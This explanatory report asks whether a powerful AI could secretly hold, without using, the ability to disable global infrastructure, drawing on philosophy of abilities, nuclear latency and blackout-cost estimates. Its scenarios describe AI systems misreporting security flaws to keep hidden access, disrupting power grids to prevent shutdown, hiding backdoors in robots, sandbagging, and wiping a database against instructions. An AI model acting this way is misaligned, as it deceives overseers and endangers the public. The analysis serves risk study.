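# Whether a powerful AI could secretly hold the ability to disable global infrastructure without using it

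## What the question asks

An artificial intelligence (AI) system might be able to disable electricity, communications, banking or other essential services across much of the world, yet never try. Its developers and operators might not know it had this ability. Most of the subject concerns the gap between such an ability, which published tests have not shown in any system, and the fast-growing hacking skill that they have shown.

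The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines "critical infrastructure" as organisations, facilities and systems of major importance to the functioning of society, in sectors such as food, energy, transport and public administration. Disabling infrastructure means stopping the service it provides, which is different from stealing data or money from its providers.

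In a hypothetical case, an electricity company, a cloud provider and a telephone operator all use the same AI system to look for flaws in their software. The system reports most of the flaws it finds but leaves some out, and nobody checks closely enough to notice. After two years, the unreported flaws together would let it shut down services on several continents, but it doesn't use them. It keeps producing reports, and the customers renew their contracts.

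The flaws missing from the reports are fictional, but the AI's access is less so. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* describes AI models that may increasingly have privileged access to the defences and weak points of government agencies and infrastructure operators, and mentions reports that the US National Security Agency already uses limited-release models to scan for exploitable flaws.

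### Four claims

The possibility is really four claims joined together:

1. An AI system has the ability to disable infrastructure: if it tried, it would probably succeed.
2. The ability reaches global infrastructure, rather than one company, one city or one country.
3. Nobody knows about the ability.
4. The system does not use it.

The question is whether a powerful AI could have the ability to disable global infrastructure, keep that ability secret, and not use it. Any of these conditions can hold while another fails. A system might be able to black out only a single city. A developer might announce its model's hacking skill in a press release, so the ability would not be secret. A system might hide an ability for a year and then use it.

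Secrecy and non-use are also very cheap claims if the ability does not exist. Nobody knows of a toaster's power to stop the world's telephones, and the toaster has never used it. So a world in which the lights stay on is exactly what one would expect if no AI system had the ability, and also what one would expect if a system had it and left it alone. (This is annoying, but it is the situation.)

The four claims together can be no more probable than the least probable of them, and are usually much less probable. As an illustration, someone who gave the ability claim a 50% chance, and each further claim a 50% chance assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together a one in sixteen chance. A strong case for one claim should therefore not make anyone much more confident that all four are true.

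Each claim therefore needs its own test. Evidence about ability comes from what AI systems manage to do when testers ask for their best. Evidence about reach comes from how power grids, cables and software fail, and how much of the world depends on the same parts. Secrecy depends on what developers' tests and monitoring would catch, and non-use depends on what systems do when they have an opportunity, and why. We learn something about ability when a model can take over a company's network, but very little about whether the same methods would work on ten thousand networks at once.

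### Terms from AI and computer security

A trained AI model is a very large collection of numbers. As Bengio and colleagues explain, the model passes data through layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. Nobody writes the resulting skills in by hand, and how models work internally remains poorly understood. A developer can therefore have every number in a model and still be unable to tell from them what the model can do, which is the main reason the secrecy claim isn't obviously absurd.

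Developers often continue training a model on narrower material, such as radiological images, to make it better at one kind of work. This further training, called fine-tuning, changes the model's weights, so a test done beforehand may understate what the model can do afterwards.

The weights are also easy to duplicate. Anyone who has them and enough computer chips can run many copies of the model at once, each on a different part of a problem. A model that is good at finding software flaws can therefore do the work of many skilled people, with the number limited by the hardware.

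An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands. A chatbot that can only write text about a computer network may have the same weights as an agent that can run commands on it, so what a model could do to the network depends on its tools as well as its weights.

Misalignment means that an AI system has goals that differ from those its developers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can arise. First, the specified goal may be a poor stand-in for the one people want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but not at answering correctly. Second, the model may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin,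 the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

In this report, an AI system "secretly holds" an ability if it has the ability and no person knows it does. The system need not be conscious. Bengio and colleagues, for example, define deception by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about whether the system is conscious.

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could exploit, and a patch is a repair for it. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could repair it, so called because they have had zero days to do so. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it is no longer a zero-day, but a machine stays exposed until its owner installs the patch.

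Industrial control systems are the computers that operate physical equipment such as generators, pumps and switches. They are often separate from a company's office computers, so an intruder who can read an electricity firm's email may not be able to turn off the power. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people can try out attacks without harming anyone. Much of what is known about AI hacking comes from cyber ranges, and the value of this evidence depends on how closely the range resembles a real network that people defend.

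### Where the worry comes from

*GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (Steinhardt, 2023) contains an early and unusually concrete version of the question. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, imagined an AI system of about 2030 with superhuman hacking skill, human-level planning, and the ability to copy itself and think five times as fast as a person. He described four ways such a system could lead to catastrophe, by which he meant human extinction, permanent disempowerment, or the permanent loss of key infrastructure.

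In one scenario, a user tells an AI system to collect everything it can find about physics and leaves it running for weeks. Gathering information becomes its overriding aim. It breaks into other computers to run more copies of itself. It predicts that people will try to shut it down, so it disrupts power grids, communication networks and defence systems to stop them.

The speed comes from running many copies at once. Steinhardt assumed that the system needs at most 10<sup>14</sup> calculations to produce one token (a word or piece of a word), and that humans think at roughly four tokens a second. One copy at human speed then needs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second. Hardware that performs 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second can run 2,500 copies, and one smaller cloud company owned more than three times that capacity in 2023. In a week, the copies do 2,500 weeks of thinking, or about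 48 years. Steinhardt supposed that the system would spend much of that time finding zero-days.

Another scenario, the one in which infrastructure itself is disabled, begins with a government that uses a self-copying AI system for a cyberattack on a limited target. The copying process corrupts the limits on its targets, and some copies spread to whatever machines they can reach. They find new flaws as fast as people repair the old ones, until humanity permanently loses the use of its digital devices.

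The closest match to a held ability is a third story, about business competition. An AI system that runs a company hides a backdoor and a weapon in cheap household robots, and then waits until people have bought hundreds of millions of them. For as long as the wait lasts, the ability exists, nobody knows, and the system does not act. (The fourth scenario concerns terrorists and an engineered virus.)

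Steinhardt put the chance that something like each of these is possible at all at between 3% and 20%. He did not call any of them individually likely or present them as forecasts. A computer security researcher he asked was very uncertain how many machines an AI system could hijack, and said that infecting a large fraction of the world's computers may no longer be feasible. Systems engineers he also asked expected a large model spread across hijacked home computers to run about a thousand times less efficiently than on specialised chips.

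The engineers' objection is a good one against a fugitive AI system, but it is weaker here because a system that has not yet done anything suspicious runs on its developer's computers and has no need to steal any. Steinhardt also considered that route, but left it out of the physics scenario because large data centres have safeguards that would make it hard for the system to go unnoticed.

In April 2026, people began to have this worry about a real system. Anthropic, an American AI company, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, but withheld it from the public. Through a programme named Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 technology and security companies access so that they could repair the flaws the model had found. That same week, PauseAI, a campaign group that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, published *Anthropic has just built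 an AI that could take down the internet*. The article ends with an appeal to readers to write to politicians and join protests.

PauseAI conceded that a large disaster might not be imminent while Mythos Preview was kept private, but objected that "the existence of Anthropic's new AI system has made such a disaster possible". The argument is that anyone with such a model could attack the software on which the world's infrastructure depends. Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Several were in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, including those used by banks, hospitals and power grids. Repair is slow, and many industrial control systems may never receive a patch.

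Anthropic itself reported the discoveries. PauseAI's inference from them to global collapse is less well supported. The article says the Linux flaws give an attacker complete control of a computer remotely. In a longer analysis, PauseAI describes them as a way to go from ordinary user access to complete control, which is serious but requires the attacker to already have access to the machine. PauseAI also acknowledges that, according to Anthropic's system card (the document in which the company describes a model and its tests), Mythos Preview found no new way to break a properly configured test environment with modern patches. PauseAI replies that the vast majority of real systems are not like that, which may well be right, but it gives no figure.

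A reader commenting under the article objected instead that competitors would have built a similar model within months, and that building it first and lending it to defenders may therefore prevent more harm than it causes.

PauseAI makes three of the four claims: ability, reach and non-use. It cannot claim secrecy, because Anthropic announced the model publicly. PauseAI's longer analysis also attributes the ability to Anthropic rather than to the model itself, saying that Anthropic could use Mythos Preview to compromise most of the planet's servers if it chose to.

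People who are not campaigning for a pause have raised milder versions of the concern. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warned in the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that critical failures of future AI models could widely disrupt essential services, and called for emergency plans. Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, considered the technology profoundly dangerous and thought it unclear whether defenders would win the race to protect vulnerable systems.

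### Misuse, and an AI acting on its own

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, sorts the feared catastrophes into two kinds. In one, people deliberately use a powerful AI system as a weapon. In the other, people lose control of a system, and it causes damage nobody wants by acting on goals nobody meant it to have.

The question is about an AI acting on its own. Secrecy more or less requires this, because if a criminal or a government plans to use an AI system against the world's power grids, somebody knows about the ability.

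Much of the evidence, however, comes from studies of misuse, in which a tester gives a model tools and a target, tells it to break in, and records how far it gets. These tests are good evidence of skill, since the weights are the same whoever gives the order. But because the tester supplies the goal and the access, and is watching, they are poor evidence of whether a model would choose such a goal, gain access on its own, or go unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues list three things that must come together before an AI system could escape human control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Hacking tests measure only some of the relevant capabilities.

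Bengio and colleagues also concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, and Axios repeated this in September 2026 as a finding about today's systems. But the evidence dates from before December 2025, about four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it can't establish what that model or any later one could do.

The two kinds of case can overlap. Steinhardt's runaway cyberattack starts as misuse and ends with copies that nobody directs. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, argue that policymakers have focused too much on misuse of the model. They would rather ask what a highly capable model does when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits. In one mundane example, someone asked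 the model to end a single evaluation job and it shut down others as well, which can be explained without a hidden plan.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili worry most about the combination, in which unauthorised users gain access to such a model and cause a failure they may not intend. Access may not be very hard to get. According to a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, Bloomberg reported that an outside group got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, reportedly by guessing its web address.

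## What it means to have an ability that is never used

A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, and a woman who keeps her arm by her side can still raise it. Similarly, there is no contradiction in saying that an AI system can disable infrastructure but never does. It is harder to say what would make that claim true if the system has never done it.

The most prominent answer, which philosophers call the conditional analysis, is that a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. This wording comes from the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), and David Hume wrote something like it in 1748. The analysis gets most everyday cases right and suggests an obvious test, which is to get the subject to try and then watch. The first of the four claims about AI, that the system would probably succeed if it tried, is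 the conditional analysis with the word "probably" added.

### Failing, and failing to try

In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to small red sugar balls, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He would take one from a bowl if he chose to, since nothing is wrong with his arm, but his aversion prevents him from choosing to, so he is unable to touch one. A person can therefore lack an ability even when it is true that he would succeed if he chose to act. The same could hold for an AI model that would do very well at an attack if it tried, but whose training has left it unable to try.

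The conditional can also be false when the ability is present. When a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, it is false that she would have sunk it if she had tried, but nobody concludes that she can't putt. Likewise, a single failed test doesn't show that an AI model lacks an ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model can fail one test item because the question was ambiguous or the marking software misread the answer, and therefore defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar items.

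Two stranger counterexamples come from work on the dispositions of objects. One is a crystal glass that would turn into steel whenever something was about to strike it. The other is an ordinary glass stuffed with packing foam. Neither would break if struck, but both still seem fragile. Philosophers say a fink removes the first glass's fragility just before the strike, while the foam masks the fragility of the second. An AI system would face a fink if its operator's software cancelled all the AI's passwords the instant the AI began an attack.

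Philosophers disagree about whether it has the ability in the meantime. Michael Fara defined an ability as a disposition to do the thing when one tries, and a disposition can exist even if something would remove it or block its effect whenever it was triggered. Randolph Clarke objected that if something outside my control would stop me whenever I tried, I am, in an ordinary sense, unable to do it. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, also found that accounts like Fara's inherit some of the problems of the conditional analysis. Both senses are useful for AI. A grid operator wants to know whether the system could cause a blackout today, with the password software running. Someone deciding whether to switch that software off needs to know what the software has been preventing.

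Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues proposed one repair, that a person is able to do something if some action is practically available to her and she would do the thing if she tried that action. This handles Lehrer's sugar-ball case, because choosing a ball isn't available to the man, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they do not explain what makes an action available. Romy Jaster proposed another repair, that someone has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. The golfer easily meets this standard, and testers can at least estimate a proportion.

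Having an ability can also mean having control over the result. A person who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six, but only in a weak sense. Anthony Kenny gave the example that he can pick a card that is either red or black on request, but he can't pick a red one on request, or a black one. An AI system might be able to cause a serious outage somewhere without being able to choose where. If it crashes a telephone network by mistake, that shows only that it can cause such a crash in the weak sense that a dice player can roll a six.

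### A pianist without a piano

A trained pianist on a long flight can play the piano, in the sense that she has learned how and hasn't forgotten. She also can't play the piano, because there isn't one on the plane. Philosophers say that she has the general ability and lacks the specific ability, which she regains when she sits down at a keyboard. (The encyclopedia's own example is a tennis player miles from any court.)

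Kadri Vihvelin drew a related distinction between narrow abilities, which depend only on what someone is like inside, and wide abilities, which also depend on the surroundings. Exact duplicates have the same narrow abilities. Duplicating a person is a thought experiment, but developers copy AI models all the time. If one copy of a model has a narrow ability, so does every other copy, even if one runs in a sealed laboratory and another helps to manage a telephone network.

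Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research, make similar distinctions for policymakers. They define an AI system's capabilities as the behaviours it can perform under ideal conditions, with enough resources and its best performance drawn out. Its propensities are the behaviours it tends to display in real use. Its affordances are the resources and opportunities in its environment through which it can affect the world, such as internet access. Its permissions are what it is authorised to do with its capabilities through those affordances. For example, a system may be able to open a social media site and read the posts but have no permission to publish one.

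Capability in this sense is close to *skill*, which is what an AI system could do if it tried and had suitable tools. Skill lies in the trained model. A system's *means* include its affordances, permissions, money and running copies. A system has an *ability* when it has enough skill and means that an attempt would probably succeed. An ability that the system has not used is a *latent ability*.

Apollo's scheme has no separate category for *prepared access*, meaning entry to other people's systems, or knowledge of their flaws, that someone obtains in advance and keeps for later. An example is the flaws that the imaginary security tool in the previous section left out of its reports. They work as an affordance because they open a route into the customers' networks. But no customer authorised the tool to keep them, so a list of the permissions people have given it would not include them.

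Saying that an AI system has no permission to do something can mean that a technical barrier prevents it or only that a rule forbids it. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions to make no changes. A rule that nothing enforces may affect a system's propensity to act, but it doesn't remove the means. So if an operator says that an AI system has no permission to touch the controls of a power station, we should ask whether anything besides the instruction prevents it from doing so.

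### What "trying" means for a model

The conditional analysis assumes that the subject can try. This seems to rule out a language model if trying requires a will, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "ability" for agents. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin avoid the problem by defining trying without reference to what the model wants. In their sense, a model is trying to do something when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing that thing.

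By their definition, a model is able to do X if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds at X when its output is best explained by being directed at X. The background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the method of choosing each next word, and any tools and filters around the model. The model itself is just its architecture and weights.

Testers can check whether a model is trying by changing the task and comparing its answers. If a model answers 57 to "what is 23 plus 34?" by adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "what is" becomes "what is the sum of". A model told to answer 57 to everything gets 23 plus 34 right, but it also gives 57 for 24 plus 34, which shows that it isn't adding. Testers can detect a model that has memorised the answers to a test in the same way, by asking it questions it has never seen.

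The method would also apply to hacking tests. In a cyber range, testers could move the simulated power station to another part of the network. A model aiming at the power station should then change its route. If the testers only reword their instructions, the model should keep the same route.

Harding and Sharadin would discard every output where the model wasn't trying and count successes among the rest. This is sensible but works badly when few attempts remain, and they advise caution in such cases. For disabling global infrastructure, there will hopefully never be a genuine attempt to count. Evidence therefore has to come from smaller tasks or from the model's internals, and someone then has to argue that it extends to the larger task.

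### Five hard cases

Suppose first that a model refuses every request to attack anything. Developers produce such refusals partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fine-tunes a model using people's preferences between its answers. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often the model tries to do something, rather than whether it succeeds when it tries. The training makes only small changes to the weights, which a little further training easily undoes and the right prompts bypass. Such a model keeps its skill, and if it also has the means to attack, it has the ability.

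A perfect refuser, which no prompt whatever could get to try, would be different. Harding and Sharadin concede that we would probably say its training had removed the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. This is the man with the sugar balls again. They suggest borrowing Mandelkern's repair, and treating an action as available to a text-only model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that amounts to it. If the chance is truly zero, the ability is gone. But testers can only ever use some of the possible prompts, so they can't show that it is zero. I would treat a refusing model as having the ability, together with a low propensity to use it. (Open refusal is also different from sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose in a test.)

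Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a new model, so strictly speaking, a model that needs fine-tuning before it can do something lacks that ability. They add, though, that if very little training is enough, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability, and that the amount of computing required could measure how hard the ability is to bring out. A model that needs a few hours of training is like a pianist who is out of practice, while one that needs months of new material is more like someone who could learn the piano. It also matters who can start the training, because if only the developer can, the AI system acting alone does not have the ability. If the system can order its own fine-tuning, that is one of its means, and it has the ability after a delay.

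A model with the skill but no network connection is like a pianist on a plane without a piano. It has the general ability but lacks the specific one, because it cannot disable anything without a means of reaching a target. This is not very reassuring, since someone could connect it with a cable in a minute without changing the model.

In the fourth case, many copies can succeed together although none could alone. Harding and Sharadin say that when software chains a model's outputs together in complex ways, it seems appropriate to treat the whole arrangement as a new model. By that reasoning, the copies and the software they use to divide the work have the ability together, though no single copy has it. A developer who tested one copy could miss what the group can do even if that copy hid nothing.

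Using more copies of an AI can raise or lower an attack's chance of success, depending on the task. If ten copies must each succeed at a separate job, and each has an independent 90% chance, all ten will succeed only about 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>). If one success is enough, and each copy has an independent 1% chance, at least one of 500 copies will succeed about 99% of the time (1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>). Copies of the same model tend to fail at the same things, which raises the 35% figure and lowers the 99% figure.

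Finally, a model might never have represented to itself that it could disable global infrastructure. The conditional analysis doesn't require it to. People discover abilities by accident, and they had them beforehand. Some philosophers link ability to a kind of knowledge. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson hold that knowing how to do something means knowing of some way that it is a way to do it, but they deny that ability requires this knowledge. So the model has the ability, provided that it would work out a method once it had the goal. Without that condition, the claim is too easy to satisfy. Anyone standing in front of a safe can turn the dial to the right numbers, but most people can't open the safe because they don't know the combination. A model that could succeed only by stumbling on the right commands likewise lacks the ability.

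If this last model does have the ability, it stays silent and inactive because nothing in it represents the option. It isn't hiding the ability or holding back from using it, but all four claims could still be true of it.

### How likely, and how soon

Ability comes in degrees. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper about how models learn to reason, sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them within a fixed computing budget. If that probability is below a threshold very close to zero, the task counts as impossible for the model. If it is above a higher threshold, the model can do the task reliably. Between the two thresholds, results vary a lot from one attempt to the next.

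People have to choose the higher threshold, since nothing in the model determines it, and the choice depends on what is at stake. Kenny describes a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in his life. It would be silly to say he has the ability to hit it. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word at random. It has some chance of writing anything, but they think hardly any claims about its abilities are true. But they also say that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, people may care whether a model does this in any situation. A 5% chance of shutting down the world's electricity would still be an emergency, even though it would not be an ability in the sense used here, which requires probable success.

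A more exact claim about ability therefore gives a probability of this form:

P(success within time *t* | the system tries, under conditions *C*)

Whether an AI system has the ability to disable global infrastructure depends on how much time it has and on conditions such as its tools and access, the number of copies running, the state of the target's defences, and whether anyone is watching. Time matters because an attempt may take a lot of work. As an example with invented numbers, a system that decided to cause a global outage might have a 1% chance of succeeding within an hour, 20% within a month and 70% within a year. That system has the ability to cause an outage within a year, but not within an hour.

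*Lead time* is the time between a decision to act and the effect. Prepared access shortens it because the slow work of finding flaws and getting into networks is already done. Two equally skilled systems could therefore have very different lead times, and defenders would have less opportunity to notice and stop an attempt by the one with the shorter lead time.

Specifying the lead time also helps when a system lacks the means to do something but could get them. Stix and colleagues count such means when they define a "state of vulnerability". That seems right, but without a time limit, almost everyone would count as able to do almost anything. Someone who has never flown would count as able to fly an airliner because they could learn to over several years.

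### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Governments have long worried about abilities that other governments have not used. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, call the capacity to build nuclear weapons "nuclear latency". They counted 31 countries that had it at some time between 1939 and 2012, far more than ever built a bomb. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Scott Sagan asks how quickly a government could develop a nuclear weapon if it chose to, which adds time to the conditional analysis of ability.

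*Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) places countries on a scale using rough estimates of how long each would need to build a nuclear weapon.

| Status | Time to a weapon | What the country has |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | More than 2 years | General technical capacity, with no weapons aim |
| Hedging | More than 6 months | An option it created deliberately and can reverse |
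| Threshold | 3 to 6 months | Programmes for nuclear material, basic weapon design and delivery |
| Device nearly ready | Weeks | Separate components for a crude first weapon |
| Weapons almost ready | Hours to days | Nuclear cores and explosive packages, kept apart |
| Deliverable weapons | None | Warheads on missiles or aircraft |

Levite and Dalton define latency as the unintended accumulation of relevant capabilities through peaceful or other military programmes, without a plan to build a weapon. An AI model resembles this case, the first row, if it learns to find security flaws because its developer wants it to write better software. Deliberately collecting prepared access would be closer to hedging or the threshold.

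The best-known measure of lead time in this field is breakout time, usually the time a country would need to produce enough nuclear material for one bomb. In February 2023 a US defence official put Iran's at "about 12 days", according to a CNN headline listed in doc.surf's *nuclear latency*. The figure is long out of date, but it shows how much an estimate depends on the endpoint chosen. It covers only the material for a bomb, whereas Levite and Dalton's threshold of three to six months is for an explosive device. An estimate for an AI system would also depend on the endpoint, since breaking into the first network could take a small fraction of the time needed to stop services on several continents.

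Levite and Dalton's scale runs from low capability and low intent to high capability and high intent, but capability and intent do not always rise together. They say Japan could probably develop nuclear weapons within months, and that there is little public evidence of active plans to do so. A country can also spend many years able to build weapons quickly without doing so. India reached the threshold before its first nuclear explosion in 1974, and probably stayed there until it decided to manufacture weapons in the late 1980s or early 1990s.

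*Nuclear Weapons Latency* describes a method for estimating the expected time until a country has a nuclear weapon, taking into account the country's motivations and intentions. That may suit a diplomat who wants to know when a bomb will appear. Applied to AI, the method would confuse ability with propensity, because a system with no inclination to attack would seem less capable of attacking.

The comparison fails in several places, most importantly on secrecy. According to an article in the security publication War on the Rocks, "everyone understands" that three countries able to make nuclear material could build a bomb quickly. Levite and Dalton's definition of a threshold strategy also includes the aim of using the status for political ends, such as deterrence. An ability that nobody knows about can't deter anyone. Even when a government hides part of its programme, some of its own officials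 know what they are building. Inspectors can also look for uranium and the plants that enrich it, whereas a skill in a model's weights leaves no such material to find.

A country with nuclear latency still has to build a weapon, and others may notice and object while it does. An AI system with the skill, the means and enough prepared access would have nothing left to build. Its position would be closer to that of a country with warheads on its missiles, in the last row of the table, except that its lead time could suddenly get longer if defenders repaired the flaws it relied on.

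People have built nuclear weapons and set them off, so a government that estimates breakout time knows roughly how much uranium a bomb requires. But nobody has ever disabled the world's infrastructure, so there is no comparable figure for how many power grids, cables and computers an attacker would have to stop.

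## What disabling global infrastructure would take

The claim that an AI system could disable global infrastructure might mean that telephones would fail on five continents for an afternoon, or that the whole world would go without electricity for months. To tell such claims apart, it is enough to estimate roughly how many people would lose a service, how long they would go without it, and how hard it would be to restore.

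### Area, duration and repair

A simple measure of an outage is the number of people who lose a service multiplied by the number of days they go without it:

disruption (in person-days) = people affected × days without service

This measure is crude. If everyone on Earth lost electricity for about two hours, the disruption would come to 700 million person-days, the same as if 100 million people lost electricity for a week. The week-long outage would be much worse. A hospital can get through two hours on its backup generator, but within a week the generator needs more fuel, and the pumps that supply the fuel may need electricity too.

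How long an outage lasts depends mostly on what repair is needed. If attackers switch off equipment, an engineer can often switch it back on the same day. Replacing a destroyed large transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity between long-distance and local lines, can take many months because a new one has to be built. Steve Burns of the Institute for Security and Technology wrote in October 2025 about a transformer shortage that could threaten the resilience of the US electricity system.

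An outage can also last a very long time without covering a large area. Hurricane Maria left people in Puerto Rico without electricity for months in 2017, and according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) it did $90 billion of damage, or 87% of the island's yearly economic output. If all of the island's roughly three million people had gone without power for 100 days, that would have been 300 million person-days. (Many got it back sooner, and the $90 billion includes buildings that the storm wrecked.)

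The table uses round numbers to show how far apart different outages are.

| Outage | People | Duration | Person-days | Repair | Nearest real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 200,000 | 6 hours | 50,000 | Switching equipment back on | Ukraine, 2015 (hacking) |
| National | 50 million | 12 hours | 25 million | Restarting a whole grid | Spain and Portugal, 2025 (accident) |
| Large region, long | 100 million | 1 week | 700 million | Replacing some equipment, or repeated restarts | None from hacking |
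| Worldwide, short | 8 billion | 1 day | 8 billion | Restarting every grid | None |
| Worldwide, long | 8 billion | 3 months | 720 billion | Replacing equipment faster than factories normally make it | None |

A worldwide blackout of three months would be about a thousand times as large as a week-long blackout affecting 100 million people. The week-long blackout would be more than ten thousand times as large as the local one.

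### A blackout that costs $100 billion

The week-long regional blackout in the table comes from *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a study by the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI asked what it would take for an AI-enabled attack on the US grid to cause $100 billion in economic damage. OpenAI also tracks AI capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage (Halstead and Righetti, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, 2026).

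GovAI estimates that around 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week. That is four orders of magnitude, or about ten thousand times, more disruption than any cyberattack on a power grid has caused so far. The best-known attack makes it possible to check this. In 2015, Russian military hackers broke into the Ukrainian grid and, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), left over 200,000 people without power for several hours. Other accounts give about 225,000 customers and up to six hours, so the comparison is:

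Ukraine: 225,000 customers × 6/24 of a day = 56,250 customer-days

GovAI's scenario: 100,000,000 people × 7 days = 700,000,000 person-days

Ratio: 700,000,000 ÷ 56,250 ≈ 12,400

A customer here is an electricity connection, which often serves a whole household. With 2.5 people per connection, the ratio falls to about 5,000. But six hours is the long end of the range, and if the average outage lasted three hours, the ratio would double to about 10,000, which supports GovAI's figure of "four orders of magnitude".

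A more recent attack may have been larger than the one in Ukraine. Caracas lost power before dawn on 3 January 2026, while US forces were seizing the Venezuelan president, and an article from Georgia Tech attributes the blackout to a cyber operation rather than to bombed towers or cut lines. Even if all of the city's roughly three million people lost power, the blackout would have had to last nearly eight months to match GovAI's scenario.

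GovAI looked at two ways attackers could cause a blackout this large. They could physically damage critical grid equipment, or they could trigger a cascading blackout, in which each failure causes others, and then keep the power from coming back. GovAI found no single narrow technical bottleneck in either. The main obstacle is having to coordinate many different capabilities against dozens to hundreds of targets.

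The more targets attackers need, the harder it is to stay hidden. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that attackers have to break into every target in advance and stay there until the chosen day, and that defenders have an independent 2% chance of discovering each intrusion. The chance that defenders discover nothing is 82% with ten targets but only 13% with 100. In practice, the attackers would probably fare worse, since anyone who finds one intrusion can warn the other sites.

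This much work normally takes a large organisation. Halstead and Righetti use a scale of hacking operations from RAND, a research organisation. The second-highest level is roughly what 100 experienced people could do in a year with up to $10 million, and the highest is what 1,000 people could do over several years with up to $1 billion. An AI system running as thousands of copies might replace many of those people, though the copies would still need access to each target. The next section covers some evidence that AI agents can coordinate.

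GovAI thinks the most capable states may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack, and that the prospect of retaliation or escalation deters them outside active conflict. If so, some governments already have roughly the kind of latent ability that people fear in AI, though only over one country's grid. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a smaller attack, in which a state-level group wants the option to black out a large part of the US grid at short notice during a future crisis. The group aims to cause billions of dollars in losses, but not so much damage that the United States would be certain to retaliate. About a million customers lose power, more than four times as many as in Ukraine.

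GovAI considers a $10 billion attack qualitatively easier than a $100 billion one. In its larger scenario, each person-day without power costs about $143. At that rate, $10 billion in damage would require 70 million person-days without power, such as ten million people losing power for a week. The cost probably doesn't rise this evenly, because the last days of a long blackout do more harm than the first. GovAI also thinks $10 billion may be a more useful threshold for deciding when AI developers need extra safeguards. An AI system that let unskilled people cause a $100 billion blackout would probably pose more serious risks in other fields, so developers would have other reasons to worry.

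*Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, describes a similar disaster scenario. In it, hackers attack the Eastern Interconnection, a grid that serves roughly half the country, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Insurance Journal's summary says the attack blacks out 15 US states and Washington, D.C., leaving 93 million people without power. It costs the US economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, and insurers pay between $21.4 billion and $71.1 billion in claims.

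These costs look far higher than GovAI's, but the two blackouts are about the same size. In the middle version of the Lloyd's scenario, half of the power is back after three days and 90% after three weeks. If it returns at a steady pace within each period, the average person is without power for about 7.7 days, which makes a little over 700 million person-days. Lloyd's put the direct losses in that version at about $130 billion, fairly close to GovAI's $100 billion. Its total of $544 billion adds the effects on the wider economy over five years. (Later researchers have often started from the Lloyd's figures, so this agreement may not be independent confirmation.)

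Neither estimate shows that anyone could carry out the attack. In the Lloyd's scenario, hackers damage fifty generators, and engineers disagree about whether hackers could do that outside a controlled test. Fortune (2015) reported that Lloyd's considered the scenario technologically possible but not necessarily likely, and gave it a benchmark of 1 in 200. Insurers commonly use a 1 in 200 chance in any year to test whether they could pay their claims, so the figure doesn't measure how often hackers succeed.

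### Software that spreads by itself

Attacks on power grids require separate work at each target. A worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to the next, avoids much of this work because the attacker doesn't have to break into each computer. In another GovAI report, Halstead and Righetti studied worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data.

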